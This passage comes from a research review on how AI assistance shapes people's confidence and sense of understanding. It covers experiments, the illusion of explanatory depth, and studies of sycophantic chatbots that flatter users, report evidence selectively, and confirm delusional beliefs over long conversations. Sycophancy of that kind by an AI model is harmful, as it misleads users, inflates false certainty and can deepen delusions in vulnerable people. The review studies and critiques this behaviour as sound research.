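The free-choice results exaggerate the effect of advice because people who declined it were already more confident planners and may have been better ones. The differences were smaller under random assignment, which removes this problem. Advice still made plans more complete and made deleted steps less likely to appear.

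Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people did not check the advice thoroughly, even though the most complete plan for each event earned a $10 bonus. Most people who worked alone also left out these steps, so the advice seems to have worsened a common oversight.

### Confidence after receiving advice

Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that assigned advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The evidence is good for confidence in the AI, which ended up 0.24 standard deviations higher among people who received advice, after adjusting for their initial ratings.

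The evidence about self-confidence is much weaker. Among people who began with average self-confidence, final ratings were about the same with or without advice (*p* = .999). The groups differed only in how closely final ratings followed initial ones (*p* = .042). With advice, people who began one standard deviation below average finished about 0.11 standard deviations higher than they would have without it, and people who began one standard deviation above average finished about 0.11 lower. Advice may therefore have reassured unsure planners, but it did not raise self-confidence overall.

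Even this result calls for some caution. The researchers had planned to stop at 200 participants if the results were conclusive, and continued to 300 because the results were not. A *p*-value just below .05 is weaker evidence after a second look at the data.

Any gain in confidence also seems to have been limited to the task people had help with. Everyone planned the fourth event alone, and people who had received advice on the second and third were no more confident about the fourth than the others. This is consistent with the logic study, where participants' opinion of their unaided ability did not change. The more lasting shift in *As Confidence Aligns* followed 40 predictions made alongside an AI, while the planners saw only two pieces of advice.

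When people could choose whether to take the advice, self-confidence rose most among those who declined it. They may have found that they could manage without it, or wanted to justify turning it down.

### The choice to rely on AI

If people know how good they are at planning, the more confident ones should write more complete plans. They did in the random-assignment experiment, and advice did not significantly change this relationship (*p* = .154). In the free-choice experiment, the more confident people among those who took advice wrote slightly less complete plans. Colombatto and colleagues infer that the link between confidence and accuracy depends on people's decisions to rely on AI, not on exposure alone.

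This could happen without anyone misjudging their own ability. Confident people copied less of the advice, which was more detailed than most people's own plans, so they could easily end up with less complete plans. They had also rated their confidence before they saw the advice for that event, so the advice could change the plan but not the rating that the researchers compared with the plan.

The contrast between the experiments is also less certain than it looks. The result in the free-choice experiment barely reached significance (*p* = .046), and among people who declined advice, the link between confidence and completeness was not clearly different from zero. The second experiment was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of exposure.

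### Testing the idea of decoupling

Koch uses the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, among others, to argue that AI causes "metacognitive decoupling": people's output improves much more than their understanding, their opinion of themselves rises about as much as their output, and the match between their confidence and their competence gets worse or fails to improve. Koch expects the problem to be smaller for people with other evidence of their ability, such as expertise or outside feedback.

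In the logic experiments, ChatGPT raised participants' scores and their estimates of those scores by almost the same amount. This seems to support the claim that people's opinion of themselves follows their output, but a test score also measures accuracy, so participants may have correctly recognised that ChatGPT was improving their results.

Event planning is a slightly better test, because a plan can look thorough and still lack an important step. Assigned advice made plans 12 percentage points more complete without raising average self-confidence, which counts against Koch's account. This result isn't decisive, because people rated their confidence "in planning this event" rather than the quality of their plans.

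Koch describes the gap between actual and estimated performance as widening with AI, but the second logic experiment does not show this. The definition of decoupling allows for a gap that stays the same, which makes it very broad. It would cover any tool that improves people's results without improving their judgment of those results.

Using ChatGPT did not clearly weaken the link between people's estimated and actual scores in the second logic experiment. The correlation was 0.34 with ChatGPT and 0.25 without it, so estimates were a poor guide to who had scored well in both groups. Neither Fernandes and colleagues nor Colombatto and colleagues tested what people had understood, so it is still unclear whether AI improves output more than understanding.

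*Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education*, a small trial with medical students, fits the decoupling account better. Students felt more confident about applying information when they used a chatbot, but their test performance did not significantly improve. The trial had so few students that it could have missed a real improvement.

People can also misjudge other benefits of AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI more often than people said they would prefer to, especially on easy tasks. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort.

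People who overrate themselves may also use AI too little. Koch describes a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

Few researchers have measured how accurately people judge their own performance after using AI. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, a review of 60 studies, found only one that did, and it used a diagnostic feedback system instead of generative AI. A stronger test of whether confidence rises independently of accuracy would first measure how well each person does alone and how well they think they did. It would then give an AI to a randomly chosen group and vary how polished its answers look without changing how often they are right. If people's estimates of their own performance rose with the polish, they would be judging themselves by how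 the answers look. If the estimates rose only with accuracy, people would be overrating themselves about as much as they did before they had help.

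## Feeling that one understands more than one does

A person who copies ChatGPT's answers may guess their score correctly and still be unable to explain any of them. Score estimates therefore miss another kind of unwarranted confidence, the feeling of understanding a subject. Psychologists knew this feeling was unreliable well before chatbots existed.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people feel that they know how a zip works until they have to say how the slider makes the teeth lock together. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their test, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered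 a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower afterwards.

People overestimated their knowledge of how things work more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who doesn't know a capital usually notices at once, but a person can picture a zip and use one every day without noticing that they don't know how it works.

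A fall in the rating doesn't show exactly how wrong the first rating was. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people may confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing its mechanism. For example, someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. If participants understood the first question that way, they may have fairly rated their knowledge of how to use the thing. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand an unrelated one, so part of the fall seems to be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

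People can also learn without rating their own understanding any higher. In *Better Together?* (2024), explanations of an AI system improved participants' understanding, but most rated their understanding the same as before. They had learned how much there was to know and were judging themselves by a higher standard.

### Searching the internet

Looking things up can make people feel more knowledgeable about subjects they haven't looked up. In nine experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), some participants searched the internet for explanations and others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to unrelated questions, and those who had searched rated themselves higher.

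Looking up how zips work doesn't teach people about the weather, so the higher ratings that searchers gave their own knowledge were unwarranted on average. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for the time people spent, what they read and how freely they could search. People who had searched also expected their brains to be more active while they answered the unrelated questions, which suggests that they were rating the knowledge in their heads and not what they could look up.

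The act of searching seems to matter more than the information it produces. According to PsyPost's *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015), searching still inflated people's estimates of their own knowledge when they failed to find an answer, but the effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers supplied a link. It also disappeared when the later questions were about people's own lives and couldn't be answered online.

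*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated, across four experiments, the finding that people who search for explanations rate their explanatory ability higher than people who only read the same explanations. The cause is less certain. Flanagin and Lew (2023) tested whether people overrate their own knowledge because online information is easy to take in, and found only "qualified support" for that idea.

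People may also feel they understand something when they know that somebody else does. In an experiment in *You Understand, So I Understand*, participants rated their own understanding of a scientific finding at 3.11 when told that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when told that scientists did not. But being told that scientists understood the finding raised participants' belief that the phenomenon existed by about as much, from 2.73 to 3.13. They may therefore have rated their understanding higher partly because the finding seemed more credible.

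The effect of searching may not extend to chatbots. In two experiments from a 2026 undergraduate thesis, with 223 and 290 people, participants who had looked up answers with ChatGPT became less confident that they could explain unrelated things than participants who had thought about the questions unaided. Studies of search engines found the opposite. Because this is student work, the experiments need repeating.

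### Learning from AI summaries

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared chatbots and search engines in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. In the first, 1,104 people learned about planting a vegetable garden and then wrote advice on it, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

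*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that people who had used AI felt they had learned less and wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know where the advice came from, rated the AI users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy.

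These results are evidence against the idea that AI summaries always create an illusion of understanding. The AI users seem to have had shallower knowledge, but they noticed that it was shallower. They may still have overrated what they knew, since the experiments compared them with people who had used a search engine, and searching inflates people's view of their own knowledge. However, the search users also wrote better advice, so their greater confidence was at least partly warranted.

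Melumad and Yun think the difference arises because a summary spares people the work of finding and combining sources. They found this difference even when the AI and web results contained the same core facts. In an eight-day field experiment, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026, *Learning by Chatting?*) found that people who used ChatGPT let it select much of the information and felt less in control of their search than people who used Google.

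The participants in Melumad and Yun's experiments were paid regardless of how good their advice was, and many had no reason to care about the topic. A person who wants to grow vegetables might ask a chatbot more questions than they did and learn more.

### Felt and tested understanding after an AI explains

Research on this illusion in AI began with systems that explain their own decisions. Such a system might show a loan applicant how much their income and debts each counted towards a refusal. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and Butz (2021) examined whether people without technical training could work out from such individual explanations how the system behaves in general. Participants felt they understood the system less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

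People can have the same feeling when the explanations are poor. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw an AI's explanations and then tried to predict its decisions in 20 new cases. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the explanations were only 70% or 55% correct, 40% and 37% still agreed, and prediction accuracy fell more steeply than the share who agreed. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only among those who had fully correct explanations and also predicted accurately, so the others had little sense of how badly they were doing.

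Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol describe in plain language charts that showed how other AI models reach their decisions. Among 128 participants, the descriptions raised felt understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gain was largest for people who had seen the fewest such charts, who are probably also the least able to notice a mistake in a description. Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants actually understood the charts better.

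*Overconfidence without Understanding* applied Rozenblit and Keil's method to a chatbot. It divided 102 university students into three groups. One group asked a custom version of ChatGPT four questions and received answers the researchers had prepared. Another read the same texts without a chatbot, and a third got no material. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations and then rated them.

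The difference between students' predictions and their later ratings was largest in the chatbot group, which also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who had read the same texts. Because the texts were identical, their content and clarity can't explain these results. Students may have read less carefully when the text arrived as an answer to their own question. The larger difference could mean that they expected too much of themselves, or that they correctly recognised afterwards that their explanations were poor. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each group had only about 34 students if the groups were equal.

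*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four kinds of chatbot in a study of 85 participants, most of them students. Participants spent a few minutes learning an academic concept, rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question that a researcher graded out of 3. One chatbot was a standard one that gave a single full answer, another asked users to explain the concept back to it and corrected them, a third presented counterarguments, and a fourth gave hints.

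| | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Graded understanding (0 to 3) | Felt, as a share of the scale | Graded, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 4.65 | 1.90 | 91% | 63% |
| Chatbot that asked for explanations | 4.32 | 2.36 | 83% | 79% |

The last two columns put both measures on a common scale. They are only a rough guide, because nobody told participants that a rating of 4 should mean earning three-quarters of the marks.

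The evidence that people who only read a chatbot's answer feel surer and know less is weaker than the averages suggest. Grades for this task did not differ significantly between the four chatbots (*p* = .156). The paper also reports identical statistical test results for felt and graded understanding in four of six comparisons, probably by mistake, so it isn't clear whether the small difference in felt understanding was more than chance.

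The results were clearer on a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale. Users of the standard chatbot averaged 1.40 out of 4, significantly less than those who got hints (*p* = .002). Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the standard one left people understanding the material less, or overestimating their understanding more, than a textbook would have.

### When people do learn more

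AI explanations often improve people's test scores. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, combined 12 studies of language models as personal learning aids, with 955 students. Students who used the AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on knowledge tests (margin of error 0.13 to 0.94). The results varied so much that a similar trial could plausibly find anything from a large loss to a very large gain, and the reviewers had very low certainty in the estimate. *The calculator analogy* describes four other meta-analyses from 2025 that also found generally positive effects on achievement, with important caveats.

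In *ReLay* (2026), people understood medical research better after reading an AI's summary and asking it questions than after reading a summary written by a person. The AI's summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398, which may have helped. The number of questions people asked did not predict how much they gained.

A stronger feeling of understanding after using AI may be partly or wholly justified. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, students who prepared with a course chatbot rated their understanding of a disease 1.1 points higher afterwards on a five-point scale, compared with 0.5 points for those who used ordinary materials. The ratings alone don't show whether the chatbot group learned more or only felt that they had. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another study,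 in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

Too few researchers test whether people understand as much as they think they do. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) found 21 studies of generative AI and similar tools, which relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. They deliberately collected only evidence of harm, so the review can't show how often AI helps people understand.

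### Illusions of understanding in science

Scientists may be subject to the same illusion. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) cites a warning by Messeri and Crockett (2024) about illusions of understanding in science that uses AI. Their concern is that AI could help scientists produce more while they understand less. They distinguish three illusions:

- An illusion of explanatory depth, in which scientists take an AI's accurate predictions for an understanding of why something happens.
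- An illusion of exploratory breadth, in which they believe they are considering every hypothesis worth testing but consider only those that AI tools can test.
- An illusion of objectivity, in which they think that an AI has no point of view, or represents all of them, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

This is an argument about what could happen, without an experiment that measured it. The illusion of objectivity has some support outside scientific work, since participants in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. But those participants were members of the public in short chats, whereas scientists have training and colleagues to help them notice a one-sided tool.

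A serious objection is that scientists have always relied on things they don't understand. Most biologists who use a statistical test couldn't derive it, and they trust that somebody else can. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that such illusions are universal in science, with or without AI. One example is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most probable. He then gave a verbal explanation that was wrong and would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem.

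Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, adds that having an incomplete explanation does not necessarily mean scientists are under an illusion, if they treat it as provisional. They can expose their misunderstandings by stating predictions in advance and building formal models. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* cites an argument by Sullivan (2022) that people can use an AI model to understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of how the model works, though they still need evidence that its results describe the phenomenon.

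*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) replies that relying on a human expert is different because the expert understands the result, and others can question the expert and hold them to account. If an AI produces a result that no human understands, there is no such person. This loss to science is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't show that scientists think they understand more than they do. A scientist who knows that nobody understands the result has no illusion. Experiments could test whether AI makes such illusions more common, for example by asking scientists to explain findings they reached with and without AI.

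### When an AI makes a vague idea precise

An AI's agreement could add to the illusion of understanding by giving users a better version of their own idea. Suppose a café owner tells a chatbot that customers seem to like having fewer things to pick from. The chatbot says she is exactly right, calls this choice overload, and explains that comparing many options takes effort, so people put off deciding or choose something familiar. She had said nothing about effort or putting off decisions, but because the reply fits what she said, she may feel that this is what she meant all along and credit herself with an explanation she never had to produce.

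Her sense of recognition is poor evidence that she had this explanation in mind. Her remark fits other explanations equally well, such as that a short menu makes the food seem fresher, or that it keeps the queue moving. If she would have recognised any of these as her own idea, she can't tell from recognising the chatbot's explanation which one she had meant, or which is true. The chatbot makes this harder to notice by agreeing with her, because it presents the new material as something she already knew.

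This is a hypothesis that the experiments on felt and tested understanding did not test. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) makes the related argument that when people ask for personal advice, a chatbot can turn a confused account of a problem into an orderly story with reasons and consequences, which may give the user "a model-generated feeling of insight". Shiffrin and colleagues note that even statements that add nothing can feel insightful when their wording suggests a deeper explanation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that sycophantic chatbots also make people feel more understood than neutral ones do. Someone who feels understood has little reason to ask whether the reply went beyond what they had said.

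Researchers could test the hypothesis by collecting people's vague explanations, then randomly giving each person one of two incompatible precise versions and presenting it as what they had meant. If most people accepted whichever version they got, they would be mistaking the chatbot's idea for their own. Asking them later to explain it without help would show whether they had also overestimated their understanding. These are separate mistakes, and the first can be harmless. Teachers and editors often help people by putting a half-formed thought into clear words, and if the café owner can later explain choice overload without the chatbot, she understands it, whoever thought of it first.

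## How confidence builds over long and repeated conversations

When a chatbot restates a user's idea more strongly, the user may adopt the stronger version as her own view. Suppose a café owner remarks that customers seem to like a short menu, and the chatbot replies that too much choice is costing her sales. She repeats this claim in her next message, and the chatbot agrees and suggests that halving the menu could fix the problem. She decides to halve it, and the chatbot praises the plan. The chatbot agrees with a stronger claim each time, although nobody has looked at the café's sales figures.

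This loop could turn a hunch into near-certainty. Discussions of it often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that chatbots agree more as a conversation gets longer, that repeated agreement makes users more confident, and that either of these causes delusions.

### A simulated conversation of 100 rounds

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the loop with users who update their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts out 50% sure of each. Vaccines are in fact safe. Each round has four steps:

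1. The user names a side in proportion to her belief in it, as users do in the model by Batista and Griffiths.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, it says whatever best supports the user's stated view, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
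4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

The sycophancy parameter π is the share of replies that the chatbot picks to please the user. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous.

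Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The user becomes more than 99% confident in the falsehood once she has heard 12 more reports against vaccines than for them, because 1.5 to the 12th power is about 130. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that always flatters, half of the users end up nearly certain of the falsehood, and the other half become nearly certain of the truth only because they happened to lean that way early on.

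In this model, the user states the same claim more and more consistently but never a stronger one. Her consistency makes the chatbot's support more one-sided. To check that this feedback matters, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also misled some users, but at every level of π above zero it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did.

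### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

A chatbot that reports only true evidence can still choose which evidence to report. If a user wrongly says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot's report supports her 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot chooses between two headlines and reports one that supports her whenever it can. Both headlines point to safety 36% of the time, so it supports her the other 64%.

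The table shows the percentage of users who would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood. The calculation uses the same settings as Chandra and colleagues but does not limit the number of rounds.

| Share of replies chosen to please (π) | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

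The simulations had the same pattern. Truthfulness reduced the rate of spiralling, but the rate still rose with π.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. They started out treating every level of π as equally likely, and inferred from the replies both how sycophantic the chatbot was and whether vaccines were safe. These users spiralled much less often. When the chatbot could invent evidence, they spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot only if π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Heavier sycophancy was easy to detect, so users discounted the replies and stayed undecided. A truthful chatbot misled these users more than one that could invent evidence, probably because sycophancy is harder to recognise when it consists of selected facts.

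The risk that remains for informed users is small. If chatbots really were spread evenly over all levels of sycophancy, as these users assume, Bayes' rule implies that, on average, at most 1 in 99 of these users could ever become 99% sure of the falsehood. The high rates in the table are all for users who do the arithmetic perfectly but wrongly believe that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues still consider small increases dangerous, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

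### What real users can do differently

The simulated user has no other source of information. A friend who is right 80% of the time and disagrees with her would cancel out between three and four of the chatbot's supporting reports. But agreement from an AI may make people less likely to ask a friend. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly (by 0.26 standard deviations) that they had talked the matter through enough.

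The simulated user needs at least 12 rounds to reach 99% confidence, and many real conversations end sooner. But real users can return to the subject in a new chat, and a memory feature may then carry over the earlier agreement.

In the model, every reply counts as new evidence. A real user might ignore an argument they have heard four times, or might count the repetition as further support, as people often do when a source is repeated. Participants who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks felt increasingly understood by it, although users might still grow bored of praise.

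Suspecting a chatbot of flattery doesn't always stop users from spiraling into false beliefs either. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men continued to spiral even after they eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them.

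In the model, the size of the problem depends heavily on π, the share of all replies chosen to please. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50% to 70% for leading AI models, based on a test called SycEval. According to *FIGS* (2026), SycEval challenges a model's answer with a scripted rebuttal and counts any change of answer as sycophancy, even a justified one. SycEval also doesn't measure the share of all replies chosen to please. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement and found rates below 50% for every model they tested.

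### Does agreement grow with the length of a conversation?

In the model, the chatbot's level of sycophancy (π) stays the same throughout the conversation, so the spiral doesn't require a chatbot to become more sycophantic over time. If real chatbots do become more sycophantic, the risk would be higher than the model implies.

The evidence is mixed on whether past conversations make models more agreeable. Jain and Park found that giving models a user's past conversations was associated with increases in agreement of 2% for Claude Sonnet 4, 4% for GPT 4.1 Mini and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither past conversations nor memory profiles significantly changed agreement in GPT 5.1. The study compared having context with having none, so it doesn't show whether a user's two-hundredth message gets more agreement than the twentieth.

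*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites a finding from SycEval that once a model gives in to a user's claim, it often keeps agreeing in later turns. This persistence could leave a user stuck with an early mistake, but the finding doesn't show that the agreement grows over time.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes four paths that models take as a user's beliefs become more extreme. In one simulated conversation in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a user treated the model as a soulmate and talked of joining it in its world. The model kept saying that it was an AI program, gave contact details for professional help, and by the twelfth turn was urging the user to call an emergency line. Models did worse in a conversation where the danger was only implied, with a user who asked about starting a commune as cover for a cult.

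### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a working paper, reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. Its main outcomes concern relationships, but the one study that followed people over time also measured certainty. In that study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. They asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each conversation, participants rated how certain they felt about their perspective.

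Participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than those who used the challenging one, but their certainty did not differ significantly from that of people who used the neutral one. This suggests that some of the gaps in earlier experiments, which had no neutral chatbot, arose because criticism lowered people's certainty.

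Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one also had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how people rated themselves against the average person. Rathje and colleagues had found that sycophantic chatbots inflated these self-ratings after a single conversation about politics.

A separate experiment with 1,099 people looked at conflicts with others. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. This is compatible with the higher self-ratings that Cheng and colleagues found after support, since people can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

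The three-week study is good evidence that regular contact with an agreeable chatbot doesn't make people steadily more certain in general. It is much weaker evidence about the loop, because the researchers reset the chat history after every conversation and participants chose from 16 topics. A person could discuss a friendship in one conversation and their sleep in the next. A test of the loop would have people return to the same belief each time, with a chatbot that remembered what they had said.

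Certainty could also have risen within each conversation and faded before the next. In another of the five studies, 391 people rated how much certainty (confidence and clarity about what to do next) a chatbot had given them. The sycophantic version scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than the neutral one after a single conversation.

Over the three weeks, participants' relationships changed more clearly than their certainty did. By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. If this shift continued, users would talk less often with the people most likely to question a mistaken belief.

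### How often chatbots confirm delusions

Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. By that definition, the simulated users in the spiralling model are not deluded, because they would change their minds if they received enough honest evidence. The model explains how someone could become very sure of a falsehood, but not why a belief would become fixed.

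*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis led by Anthropic, estimated how often Claude confirms false beliefs in ordinary use. It covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the "reality distortion potential" of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating meant Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or given fabricated information.

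About 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300, got the severe rating. In about 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, judging by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" or actions such as ending a relationship. The researchers think the second figure is probably too low, because people don't always tell a chatbot what they have come to believe or what they have done.

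The severe rate is less certain than its decimal places suggest. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings on a four-level scale, but that measure counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement. Screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that raised moderate or severe concerns.

Among conversations rated moderate or severe, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. This fits the simulation in which a chatbot misleads people without inventing evidence. Most of these conversations escalated as users built further claims on each confirmation. In one group of severe cases, users moved from a suspicion to elaborate stories of organised surveillance, while Claude described everyday coincidences with words such as "CONFIRMED".

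These conversations resemble the loop, but the analysis can't show that Claude's agreement drove them. If a user's suspicions were already growing, the conversation would escalate with any chatbot that didn't object. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person's beliefs over weeks.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the full logs of 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many of the 19 came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Others answered public announcements or came through journalists. The researchers included only logs with signs of delusion, so the study can't show how common such cases are.

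A language model labelled the messages and marked more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. The definition was broad and included summarising what the user had said, which many assistants do routinely and these chatbots did in 36% of their messages. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Without logs from people who had no delusions, it is impossible to say whether these rates were unusual.

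After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to send them. Even in this group, half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested whether users and chatbots influenced each other. They also had logs from 19 people, apparently the same group, so the two studies are not independent. A language model labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and a statistical model estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of later ones.

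| Influence of earlier messages on later ones | Turns until the influence halves | Average effect on the odds of endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 2.5 | × 3.0 |
| User on themselves | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |

Mehta and colleagues found that a user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did the most to keep delusional content going. If this is right, a chatbot that stopped agreeing with new claims could still sustain a delusion by staying consistent with what it had already said.

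A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This is the most direct evidence for a loop in real conversations, but it shows only that a chatbot's messages help to predict a user's later ones. A conversation about faster-than-light travel will probably still be on that topic ten messages later, even if the chatbot hasn't changed what the user believes. The labels also record what people wrote, not how convinced they were, so the study can't show that anyone's confidence rose.

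People have also built delusions around radio and television, but those technologies didn't necessarily cause them. Some of the 19 people might have become deluded about something else without a chatbot. The clearest test would be to randomly assign people to chatbots that either encourage or question their delusions, but Mehta and colleagues rule this out as unethical.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed a larger set of 185 written reports, 95 from people who felt harmed and 90 from relatives, partners or others who knew someone affected. The reports came through the website of the Human Line Project, which also supplied logs for the other two studies. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The true share could be higher,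 because the form had no question about validation and people may have left it out.

Only 6% of the reports mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, but most relatives and friends gave no psychiatric history. Among the 64 respondents who said how long they had used the chatbot, the median was 12 months. That is consistent with a slow build-up, but also with long-term users being more common among people who fall ill for other reasons.

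Most of the reported harms began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Morrin and colleagues note the timing but also point out that more people were using chatbots. Only 86 reports gave a date, and the survey opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent cases best. Comparing new cases of delusion among ChatGPT users with those among users of other chatbots, before and after the update, would separate the update's effect from that of the general growth in use.

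## Methods for bringing users' confidence back into line with accuracy

A method that only makes people less confident will help some users and harm others. Suppose two people are each 80% confident in their answers, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. Lowering everyone's confidence by 20 points would leave the first calibrated and the second underconfident by 20 points. A useful method has to narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, which sometimes means making people more confident.

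### An AI that always objects

Replacing an AI that always agrees with one that always objects can make users underconfident. The second AI objects whether the user is right or wrong, so the mere fact that it objects is no evidence either way. Suppose a user who is right 80% of the time mistakes the objection for the independent opinion of an AI that is also right 80% of the time. The user's confidence would fall from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 50% (even odds). They would still be right 80% of the time, so they would be underconfident by 30 points, and their Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.25.

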